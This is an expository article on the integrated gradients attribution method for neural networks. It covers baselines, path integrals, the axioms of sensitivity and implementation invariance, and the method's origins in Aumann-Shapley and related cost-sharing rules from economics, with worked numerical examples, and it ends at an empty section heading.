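# Integrated gradients and the axiomatic approach to path attribution

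## Attributions, baselines and integrals along a path

Integrated gradients explains one output of a neural network on one input, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The method gives each number a share of the difference between the network's output on that input and its output on a reference input, often an entirely black image. It finds the shares by adding up gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each number, along the straight line from the reference to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Sarpong and Commey still describe it as the most widely used path method in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

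The rule behind integrated gradients comes from economics, where it is used to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants whose demands caused it. It goes back to work by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method mainly with axioms, properties they thought any such method should have, and gave experiments a secondary role. They argued that when a picture of the "important" pixels looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the method or the network is at fault. How much the axioms prove and how far such a proof makes an explanation trustworthy are separate questions, and both depend on what exactly the method computes.

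### A network as a function of n numbers

This section treats a neural network as a function F that takes n numbers, called features, and returns one number. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, one for the brightness of each pixel. For text, the network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and those numbers are the features.

Most networks return more than one number. An image classifier, for example, returns a score for each label, and the pixels that raise the "dog" score are not necessarily the ones that lower the "cat" score. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, treat each score as a separate function, and an explanation covers one score at a time.

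A network applies simple operations in layers, one after another. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) model a large class of networks as smooth layers, such as weighted sums, alternating with layers of ReLU units. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1, so it has a kink at zero. ReLUs can be used to form other functions. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

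The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For example, if F = x₁x₂, the output at the point (3, 2) is 6. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output to 6.02, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 2. With respect to x₂, it is 3. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives, here (2, 3). Software for training networks already computes gradients, so using them for explanations takes little extra computation.

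The gradient at x, though, describes only how small changes near x would affect the output. A feature may have changed the output a lot and still have a gradient close to zero at x, because the output has already levelled off (saturation).

### What an attribution is supposed to say

An attribution is a list of n numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the output on one input. Sundararajan and colleagues had several users in mind, including a doctor who could see which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis and a developer who could find out that a network relies on something it should ignore.

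Most of the methods discussed here are designed to produce attributions that sum to a change in the output. This property, called completeness, gives the attributions the same unit as the output. Without it, a reader could at most rank the features. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the size of a complete attribution is the amount that the feature contributed to the change, and its sign shows whether the feature pushed the output up or down. For example, if a score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one pixel has an attribution of 0.2, that pixel accounts for a quarter of the rise.

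Attributions explain a network's output, not causes in the world. If a network predicts illness from a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, a correct attribution will point to the label. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attributions from causal effects, which are what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature. Attributions can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and people rarely state those assumptions.

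### Compared with what?

A change in the output is a difference between two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this need for comparison to how people ordinarily assign blame. Someone who blames an accident on ice compares it, usually without saying so, with the same drive on a dry road. A network has no built-in second case, because every pixel always has some value and no value means "not there". The user therefore has to supply a second complete input, the baseline x', to represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues used the black image for images and the all-zero embedding for text.

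Attributions need a baseline even in the simplest models, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show in *Carefully choose the baseline*. In a linear model, the output is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ with fixed weights wᵢ. Feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), where x'ᵢ is its baseline value. The seemingly obvious answer, wᵢxᵢ, assumes a baseline of zero.

For example, if a flat's monthly rent is 10 times its area in square metres plus 50 times its number of rooms, a flat of 80 square metres with 3 rooms costs 950. Against a baseline of zero, the area contributes 800 and the rooms 150. Against a typical flat of 70 square metres and 4 rooms, which costs 900, the area contributes 100 and the rooms −50. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why the flat costs anything at all, and the second explains why it costs more than a typical flat.

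Mamalakis and colleagues ran the same comparison on a neural network that estimates the global mean temperature, with natural year-to-year variation removed, from a simulated map of one year's surface temperatures (10,512 numbers). They kept the network and the input map, for 2022, fixed and changed only the baseline. The output for the 2022 map was 15.4°C. With an all-zero map as the baseline, the network's output was almost 0°C, and integrated gradients assigned the difference mainly to the broad belt between 55° south and 55° north. With the average map of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, whose output was 14.1°C, the attributions had to sum to only 1.3°C, and regions such as the Himalayas and eastern Asia stood out. They had to sum to −0.3°C against the map for 2025, whose output was 15.7°C, and to −2.6°C against the average map for 2070 to 2100, whose output was 18°C.

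Some attribution methods use a built-in baseline of zero, so their users may never notice that they are asking the first of these questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a possible advantage of integrated gradients: users must choose the baseline explicitly, which makes clear which question they are asking.

### Adding up gradients on the way

Once a baseline x' is chosen, the difference F(x) − F(x') has to be divided among the input features. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference. Usually they differ in thousands of features, and these interact, so the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others.

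A path method divides the change in output among the n features by moving from the baseline x' to the input x in very small steps. Over each step, the output changes by approximately a sum of n terms, one per feature. Each term is the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature at the current point, times the change in the feature over the step. The sum of a feature's terms along the whole path is its attribution.

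In symbols, let γ(t) be the position at time t, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x, and let γᵢ(t) be the value of feature i at that time. The attribution to feature i is the path integral

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt.

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to the feature at the current point, and the second is the speed at which the feature is moving. Integrated gradients is the case in which γ is the straight line, γ(t) = x' + t(x − x'). Each feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which one can take out of the integral:

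IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at x' + t(x − x')) dt.

This is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, times the average partial derivative with respect to that feature along the line. In the linear model, the partial derivative is wᵢ everywhere, so the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ).

The n attributions add up to F(x) − F(x') by the gradient theorem, the version of the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths. Let g(t) = F(γ(t)) be the output at time t along the path. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of ∂F/∂xᵢ times dγᵢ/dt. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'), on the left and A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ on the right.

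The proof does not require a straight path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that the path can have corners, and that the attributions still add up to the difference in the model's output between the baseline and the input even when a feature turns back towards its baseline value along the way.

A walk over hilly ground has the same structure. Let x₁ be the distance east, x₂ the distance north, and F the height of the ground. A walker going from one place to another has the same net gain in height by every route, but how much of it comes from moving east and how much from moving north depends on the route.

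The textbook gradient theorem assumes a function without kinks, but ReLU networks have them. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable at almost every point. Lerma and Lucas object that this is too weak, citing Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They instead require that the output never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, and that F be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

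The second condition fails, for example, when F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) and the path is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). F has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so its partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on this line and the integral is undefined. Software still returns a result because it assigns ReLU a slope at zero. If F is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, a slope of 0 gives all the credit to x₂ and a slope of 1 gives it all to x₁. A path that lies entirely on a kink is a special case, but the example shows that completeness is guaranteed for real networks only under certain conditions.

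### One product, several paths

Lerma and Lucas use the function F = x₁x₂ to show how much depends on the route. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, and the input is (1, 1), where it is 1. So there is exactly 1 to divide. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and with respect to x₂ it is x₁, which gives

A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁ and A₂ = ∫ x₁ dx₂, both along the path.

On the straight line, x₁ and x₂ both equal t, so each integral is ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2 and the features share the credit equally.

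If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, the product stays at 0 during the first step because x₂ is still 0. It rises to 1 only when x₂ moves, so the attributions are (0, 1). In the opposite order they are (1, 0), so the whole change in output is attributed to whichever feature moves last.

If the path is drawn in the unit square, with x₁ along the bottom and x₂ up the side, the integral of x₂ dx₁ is the area under the path, and the integral of x₁ dx₂ is the area between the path and the left-hand side. The path divides the square into these two areas, which add up to 1. The diagonal cuts the square in half, while the route along the bottom and up the right-hand side leaves no area beneath it.

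| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Up to (0, 2), across to (1, 2), down to (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The last route overshoots and comes back. It assigns x₂ an attribution of −1, although raising x₂ never lowers the product anywhere in this region. The attributions still sum to 1. Completeness therefore does not distinguish a sensible division from a strange one, because it fixes only the total, and every path between the two points satisfies it.

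Two questions remain for anyone who wants to use such a method: which path, and from where?

For the product, an equal split looks like the only fair answer, since x₁ and x₂ play the same role. That counts against the two corner routes, but it does not single out the straight line, because any curve with half the square beneath it also gives (1/2, 1/2) for this function. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on the general grounds that it is simple and treats interchangeable features equally. Other researchers have since tried many other paths because they think the choice significantly affects the quality of the result, a view also expressed in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

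The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of path, even between baselines with the same output. The product is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the straight line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), only x₂ changes, so the shares are (0, 1). From (0, 1) they are (1, 0). Straight lines from the three baselines give the same three divisions as the three different paths did. The user has to decide what a missing feature looks like, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes every choice of baseline as carrying assumptions about this. *IG2* (2024) still found no consensus on which baseline is best.

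## How economists divided joint costs, 1974 to 2004

Economists studied how to divide joint costs long before anyone tried to divide the output of a neural network among its features. In their problem, one supplier serves several agents together, such as the departments of a university. Agent i demands a quantity xᵢ of the service, and meeting all the demands x = (x₁, …, xₙ) costs C(x). A cost-sharing method takes the demands and the whole cost function C and returns each agent's share of the cost. The shares must add up to C(x). The demands correspond to the features of a network, and the cost corresponds to its output F. The baseline is zero demand, where the cost is zero. Economists had little trouble choosing this baseline because zero demand has a clear meaning.

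Most of the methods they studied meet two requirements. Additivity requires that when a bill is the sum of two bills, say one for cables and one for staff, dividing each separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the total. Dummy requires that an agent whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing.

In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) call additivity the key to most axiomatic results since Lloyd Shapley's first paper on the subject in 1953. They treat dummy as a fairness principle that competes with another, that equal demands should be charged equally however much they cost to serve. Postal services use both principles, charging the same for a letter to a remote village as for one across town, although the first costs more to deliver, but charging more for a letter abroad. A method that splits every bill in fixed proportions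 is additive but fails dummy.

### The Aumann-Shapley share

The Aumann-Shapley method charges agent i

xᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂xᵢ at tx) dt.

The partial derivative ∂C/∂xᵢ is the marginal cost of good i, the cost of supplying slightly more of it. The integral averages this marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to x, and this average is used as a price per unit. This is the formula of integrated gradients, with C in place of F and zero as the baseline.

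The straight-line path in integrated gradients comes from the theory of games with very many players. Under Shapley's 1953 rule, the participants in a joint project arrive in random order, and each pays the cost that their arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders. In *Values of Nonatomic Games* (1974), Aumann and Shapley extended this rule to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone.

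The formula follows from there if we cut every agent's demand into tiny pieces, treat each piece as a player, and let the pieces arrive in random order. When a fraction t of all the pieces has arrived, very nearly a fraction t of each agent's pieces has arrived, because the arrivals are a large random sample. The demand served so far is therefore close to tx, and the next piece of agent i's demand adds its size times ∂C/∂xᵢ at tx to the cost. Every piece is equally likely to arrive at any stage, so its average charge is its size times the integral above. Agent i's pieces add up to xᵢ, so the agent's total charge is xᵢ times that integral.

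An organisation that pays for its telephone lines jointly can use a price per unit to decide what to charge for a call. Billera, Heath and Raanan applied the theory of nonatomic games to this problem in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978). The theory assumes very many very small players, which is reasonable here because a single call is tiny compared with the total traffic.

### The axioms of 1982

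The argument from random arrival explains where the formula comes from, but it doesn't rule out other rules. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, proved that exactly one procedure has four properties they considered desirable. In the same year, Mirman and Tauman published a similar result in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*. Their axioms concern the price per unit of each good:

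- Cost sharing: prices times quantities add up to the total cost.
- Additivity: the prices for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the prices for each.
- Positivity: if the cost never falls when a demand rises, no price is negative.
- Equal prices for equivalent goods: if the cost depends only on the total quantity of several goods, as with red and blue cars that cost the same to make, these goods have the same price.
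- Rescaling: if a supplier measures cable in kilometres instead of metres, the price per unit rises by a factor of 1,000 and the bill stays the same.

The formula follows from the axioms in stages. First, if the cost depends only on the total quantity, all units have the same price. Since the prices must recover the total cost, that price is the average cost per unit.

Rescaling extends this to weighted totals. If one unit of good 1 costs as much to supply as two units of good 2, the total cost depends on 2x₁ + x₂. Measuring good 1 in half-units turns this into a plain total, so a half-unit of good 1 has the same price as a unit of good 2.

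Additivity then covers costs that are not functions of any single total. Take the product x₁x₂ and the demands (1, 3), so that the bill is 3. The product appears in the identity

5(x₁ + x₂)² = 2x₁x₂ + (2x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ + 2x₂)².

The earlier steps determine the shares of every term except 2x₁x₂. The cost (x₁ + x₂)² is 16 for 4 units, so the shares are 4 and 12, and multiplying these by five gives 20 and 60. The cost (2x₁ + x₂)² is 25 for 5 weighted units, 2 of them from agent 1, so the shares are 10 and 15. The cost (x₁ + 2x₂)² is 49 for 7 weighted units, 1 of them from agent 1, so the shares are 7 and 42. The shares of 2x₁x₂ are therefore 20 − 10 − 7 = 3 for agent 1 and 60 − 15 − 42 = 3 for agent 2, so each agent pays 1.5 for the product x₁x₂. The integral formula gives the same answer.

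The same argument works for every polynomial, because every polynomial can be built by adding and subtracting powers of weighted totals. Positivity extends the result to the remaining smooth cost functions. Together with additivity, it implies that if one cost function rises at least as fast as another in every demand, its prices are at least as high. One can squeeze any smooth cost function between polynomials whose marginal costs are arbitrarily close to its own, so its prices must match the formula.

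The axiom about equivalent goods already contains much of the conclusion. It requires that a small customer and a large customer pay the same price per unit, and the other axioms extend that requirement to all other cost functions. A reader who rejects average-cost pricing for identical goods has no reason to accept the formula.

Economists later derived the formula from other starting points, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list several of them. Young (1985) used symmetric monotonicity, which requires, roughly, that if one good has higher marginal costs everywhere than another, its price should never be lower, even when the two goods belong to different cost functions. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* (2004) derived the formula from the ideas of potential and consistency.

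### Three ways to divide 64

Two other methods competed with Aumann-Shapley, and the three can divide the same cost very differently. For example, suppose the cost is C = (x₁ + x₂)³, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If agent 1 demands 1 unit and agent 2 demands 3, the total cost is 4³ = 64.

Both goods have the marginal cost 3(x₁ + x₂)², and Aumann-Shapley sets the price of each good by averaging its marginal cost over the points tx, for t from 0 to 1. The total at tx is 4t, so the marginal cost is 48t², which averages 16. Agent 1 pays 16 for one unit and agent 2 pays 48 for three. This is average-cost pricing, which Aumann-Shapley always gives when the goods are alike.

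The Shapley-Shubik method applies Shapley's original rule to whole agents instead of tiny pieces. If agent 1 comes first, its single unit costs 1, and agent 2 then adds 63. If agent 2 comes first, its three units cost 27, and agent 1 then adds 37. Averaging the two orders gives 19 for agent 1 and 45 for agent 2.

Serial cost sharing protects small users from the costs that large users cause. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, defined it for n agents who buy the same good. The agent with the lowest demand, q₁, pays 1/n of what it would cost if everyone demanded q₁. The agent with the next lowest demand, q₂, pays that amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the added cost of raising everyone but the first agent from q₁ to q₂. The procedure continues up to the largest demand. In the example, meeting two demands of 1 would cost 8, so agent 1 pays 4. Agent 2 pays 4 plus the remaining 56, for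 a total of 60.

Moulin and Shenker supported this rule with an argument about strategic behavior. When agents choose their demands in their own interest and each further unit costs more than the last, serial cost sharing leads to a single equilibrium, a set of demands where no agent gains by changing only their own. They showed that no other smooth mechanism guarantees a single equilibrium for all the preferences they considered. This argument doesn't apply to an image classifier, because pixel values aren't strategic choices.

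Each rule corresponds to a route through the rectangle with corners (0, 0) and (1, 3), on which every agent pays the marginal cost of its own movement:

- Aumann-Shapley follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3).
- Shapley-Shubik averages two routes along the edges, one through (1, 0) and the other through (0, 3).
- Serial cost sharing raises both demands at the same speed from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where agent 1 has everything it asked for, and then goes straight up to (1, 3).

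Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, connects these routes with the older problem of rationing a good when people claim more than is available. Suppose two agents claim 1 and 3 units, but only 1 unit is available. Proportional rationing gives them 0.25 and 0.75, a point on the straight line. Uniform rationing, which gives everyone the same amount up to their full claim, gives them 0.5 each, a point on the serial route. Random priority gives the whole unit to whichever agent comes first. As the available quantity grows from 0 to 4, each rationing rule traces the route of the corresponding cost-sharing method. Moulin describes an additive cost-sharing method, loosely, as the integral of a rationing method.

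### From two axioms to an average of paths

Three well-known methods all come from paths because every additive method with the dummy property is an average of path methods. Friedman (2004) gave a direct proof of this in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, after announcing the result in working papers in the 1990s.

For fixed demands x, the theorem concerns a method that takes any smooth cost function C with C(0) = 0 whose value never falls when a demand rises, and returns non-negative shares that sum to C(x). If the method satisfies additivity and dummy, there is a probability distribution μ over monotone paths from 0 to x, paths on which no demand ever shrinks, such that for every such C

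shareᵢ = ∫ [ ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂xᵢ at γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt ] dμ(γ).

The inner integral is agent i's charge on one path γ, and the outer integral averages that charge over paths. The distribution over paths may change with the demands x, but it is the same for all cost functions. Conversely, any such average is additive and gives a dummy agent a charge of zero. In the terms used for networks, a method that satisfies additivity and dummy is an ensemble of path methods.

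The proof is easiest to follow when the demands are whole numbers. Wang proved this version in 1999, and Moulin and Vohra derive it from a more general result that does not assume dummy. In outline, their argument has five steps:

1. Draw a grid of all the whole-number demands between 0 and x. Only the costs at these points can affect the shares.
2. Write the cost function as a sum of all-or-nothing costs, each multiplied by a positive number. An all-or-nothing cost is 0 up to some threshold and 1 beyond it, like the price of a second cable that the supplier needs only for large demands. Because of additivity, the shares of these simple costs determine the shares of every other cost.
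3. Connect each grid point to its neighbours by arrows, each of which raises one agent's demand by one unit. The shares of the all-or-nothing costs are non-negative and sum to 1. Moulin and Vohra use this, together with a classical result on matching known as Hall's marriage theorem, to construct a flow of one unit of fluid from 0 to x along the arrows. A cost's shares then depend on how much fluid crosses its threshold and on which agents pay for each crossing.
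4. Use dummy to find out who pays. Take a cost that is 1 once agent j has at least k units and 0 before that. Every other agent is a dummy, so j must pay all of it. It follows that whenever an arrow raises j's demand, j pays for that step.
5. Split the flow into separate paths from 0 to x. Each path carries a fraction of the fluid, and the fractions add up to 1. They are the weights in the average.

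In the example with the bill of 64, only four paths lead from (0, 0) to (1, 3) in whole units, because agent 1's single unit can come before, between or after agent 2's three units. If k of agent 2's units come before it, agent 1 pays (k + 1)³ − k³.

| Units of agent 2 that come first | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Weight for 16 and 48 | Weight for 19 and 45 | Weight for 4 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
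| 0 | 1 | 63 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 7 | 57 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 19 | 45 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 | 27 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three divisions are weighted averages of these four rows. Equal weights give the Aumann-Shapley shares, weights on the two extreme orders give the Shapley-Shubik shares, and weights on the first two rows give the serial shares. Whatever the weights, agent 1 pays between 1 and 37, and additivity and dummy do not narrow that range further.

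The row with 2 units in front also gives 19 and 45, the same shares as Shapley-Shubik, although the path is different. How a method divides one bill is therefore not enough to identify it, and finding the weights in the theorem requires knowing how the method behaves on all cost functions.

Without the dummy axiom, the agent who pays for a step need not be the one whose demand rises. Moulin and Vohra show that each basic method then follows a chain of growing demands and assigns each step to an agent, who pays the increase in cost at that step. One such method charges agent 1 the whole cost, whatever the others ordered.

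The theorem also assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, that the cost function is smooth, and that shares are never negative. Smoothness ensures that the partial derivatives exist at every point of every path. The whole-number version does not need smoothness because it uses differences between grid points.

The theorem depends on the requirement that shares be non-negative. Suppose a method doubles the charges in the first row of the table and subtracts those in the second. Agent 1 pays 2 · 1 − 7 = −5, agent 2 pays 2 · 63 − 57 = 69, and the sum is still 64. This method is additive and charges a dummy nothing, but a weight of −1 is not a probability, so the method is not an average of monotone paths. It violates the rule that nobody receives money from a project whose costs can only rise. That rule is easy to accept for bills, but a network's output can fall as a feature rises,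 and its attributions can be negative, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need non-decreasing positivity as an explicit axiom when they restate the theorem for models.

### Which average?

After Friedman's theorem, choosing an additive method with the dummy property amounts to choosing weights on paths. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared as a journal article in 1999, studied four further axioms that narrow the choice:

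- Scale invariance: changing the unit in which someone measures a good does not change any share. This is the rescaling axiom of 1982 again.
- Demand monotonicity: an agent who asks for more never pays less.
- Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods: if only the total quantity matters for the cost, every unit has the same price.
- Upper bound for homogeneous goods: if only the total quantity matters, there is a cap on what each agent pays. A natural cap is the whole cost of serving everyone if each of the n agents demanded as much as this agent does.

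They found that, given additivity and dummy, three pairs of these axioms determine three kinds of method. Scale invariance and average-cost pricing give Aumann-Shapley. Demand monotonicity and the upper bound give serial cost sharing. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity give the random-order methods, which average over the orders in which whole agents arrive, with any probabilities for the orders. Shapley-Shubik is the random-order method that gives every order the same probability, and singling it out requires also assuming that the agents' names don't matter. No other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy.

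| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Average-cost pricing | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shapley-Shubik | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serial cost sharing | no | yes | no | yes |

The bill of 64 shows why no method has all four properties. Average-cost pricing requires agent 1 to pay 16, but the cap on agent 1's share is 8, the total cost if each agent demanded only 1 unit. Choosing a method therefore requires a judgment, which mathematics cannot supply, about whether a small customer should pay the average price when someone else's large order has raised it.

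Scale invariance and the upper bound also conflict. Consider demands of 1 and 100, and a cost that stays at zero until the total reaches 2 and then climbs steeply. The upper bound for agent 1 is zero, so agent 1 must receive its unit before the total passes 2, when agent 2 has received at most 1 per cent of its demand. If the demands are 100 and 1 instead, agent 2 must receive its unit before agent 1 has received more than 1 per cent. But scale invariance requires both cases to use the same paths, stretched to fit the demands, and no path can meet both conditions.

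Serial cost sharing satisfies the cap and therefore depends on units. If agent 2 orders in packs of three, the demands become (1, 1) and the cost function becomes (x₁ + 3x₂)³, although the service is the same. The serial route now follows the diagonal all the way, which is the straight line in the original problem, so the shares of agents 1 and 2 change from 4 and 60 to 16 and 48. This matters little when everyone buys the same good in the same unit. But when one agent buys electricity and another buys water, raising both demands "at the same speed" has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

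The Aumann-Shapley method avoids this dependence, since stretching an axis keeps a straight line straight. But it violates demand monotonicity. When an agent demands more, the whole line tilts, possibly into a region where that agent's marginal cost is lower, and the agent's share can fall. This cannot happen on the Shapley-Shubik routes, because each agent moves from zero to its full demand while the others' demands stay fixed, so demanding more only adds cost at the end of that agent's own stretch.

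Friedman's 2004 article also compared the three methods on consistency. Suppose one agent pays its share and leaves. The remaining agents then face a new cost function, which is the old cost minus what the departed agent would pay at each level of their demands. A method is consistent if applying it to this smaller problem leaves their shares unchanged. All three methods are consistent. Friedman showed that for Aumann-Shapley and for serial cost sharing, the two-agent rule has only one additive and consistent extension to larger groups. Shapley-Shubik has several, but only one is scale invariant and independent of the agents' names. Someone who accepts additivity and consistency therefore has to justify the straight line only for two agents, because the result for larger groups follows.

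## The axioms and the method proposed for neural networks in 2017

By 2017 researchers had several attribution methods for neural networks, and these often gave different results about which pixels mattered. There was no known correct attribution to check them against. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that finding one would require fully understanding how the network reaches its output, which is the understanding the attributions were meant to provide.

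Sundararajan and colleagues considered two tests that people used to evaluate attribution methods. One test randomly changes the brightness of the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls. A large fall counts in the method's favour. But the altered photograph is unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. In the other test, someone draws a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution lies inside it. This penalises a method for correctly giving attribution to the background when the network uses it. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for instance, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

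Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concluded that no test they could think of would distinguish between three possible sources of a strange result: the altered data, the network and the attribution method. Axioms avoid this problem because one can prove that a method satisfies them without examining any images. In the paper's conclusion, they also claim that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the method, which is too strong because axioms exclude only the faults they describe.

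Later researchers also developed tests that isolate errors in the attribution method. *Do Explanations Explain* (2022) uses the network to generate input features that force a particular output, and checks whether a method's attributions satisfy an axiom. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses networks in which parts of the image have no connection to the output, so any attribution to those parts must be an error in the method.

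### Saturation and the sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues called two axioms fundamental. The first, sensitivity, applies when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs. That feature must then get a non-zero attribution, because nothing else could explain the different outputs.

The gradient at the input fails this axiom even for a network with one feature and one ReLU:

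f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 above that. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2. The graph is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the only feature gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole distance from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

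Sensitivity is a weak requirement because it applies only when two inputs differ in a single feature, which almost never happens with photographs. Even then, an attribution with the wrong sign would satisfy it. The axiom is mainly useful for ruling out methods.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that functionally equivalent networks get the same attributions. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if their internals differ. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for the axiom. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, which does not involve the network's internals. Second, training from different random starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they thought it undesirable for attributions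 to depend on those differences.

Economists never needed this axiom. A cost function is already a mathematical function, and the cost-sharing theorems work on it directly.

The paper's appendix shows the axiom failing on two small networks, here called P and Q:

P(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the networks give the same output. If x₁ is less than 1, both networks return 0.

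Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the point at time t is (3t, t). Both networks output 0 up to t = 1/2 and 2t − 1 after that. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second, so for either network integrated gradients attributes 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 · (−1/2) = −0.5 to x₂.

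DeepLIFT, an earlier method that also uses a baseline, treats the networks differently. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output between the baseline and the actual input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. It then multiplies these ratios backward from the network's output to the features.

| Step | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the ReLU that receives x₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
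| Ratio at the ReLU that receives x₂ | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Ratio at the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | 3 · 1 · 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 |
| Attribution to x₂ | −1 · 1 · 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 · 1 · 1 = −1 |

In P, the input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but the ReLU is flat for the first half of that rise. Both features pass through this unit, so both lose half their credit. In Q, the flat stretch is in an inner ReLU that only x₁ enters, so only x₁ loses credit. Sundararajan and colleagues report the same pairs of numbers for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes credit back through the network.

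Derivatives avoid the problem because they obey the chain rule. Multiplying and adding the derivatives of the layers always gives the derivative of the whole function, whatever the intermediate steps. Finite differences have no such rule in general. The paper expresses this as an inequality between one ratio and the product of two others, but the inequality as printed is wrong because the intermediate changes cancel in a single chain of units, which makes the two sides equal unless a denominator is zero. The rule fails for finite differences only when at least two signals meet in one unit. The effects of tiny changes in those signals add up, but when the changes are large, the effect of one depends on the other, and the credit a method gives each signal then depends on where in the network they meet.

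Two further methods fail sensitivity on P. If x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1, so x₂ must get a non-zero attribution. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, which send a modified gradient back through the layers, both give it zero. They block negative signals, and the signal that arrives at ReLU(x₂) is negative.

A method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs automatically satisfies implementation invariance, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) notes. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. It can still fail sensitivity, because that whole neighbourhood may lie where the function is flat.

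### From many short steps to integrated gradients

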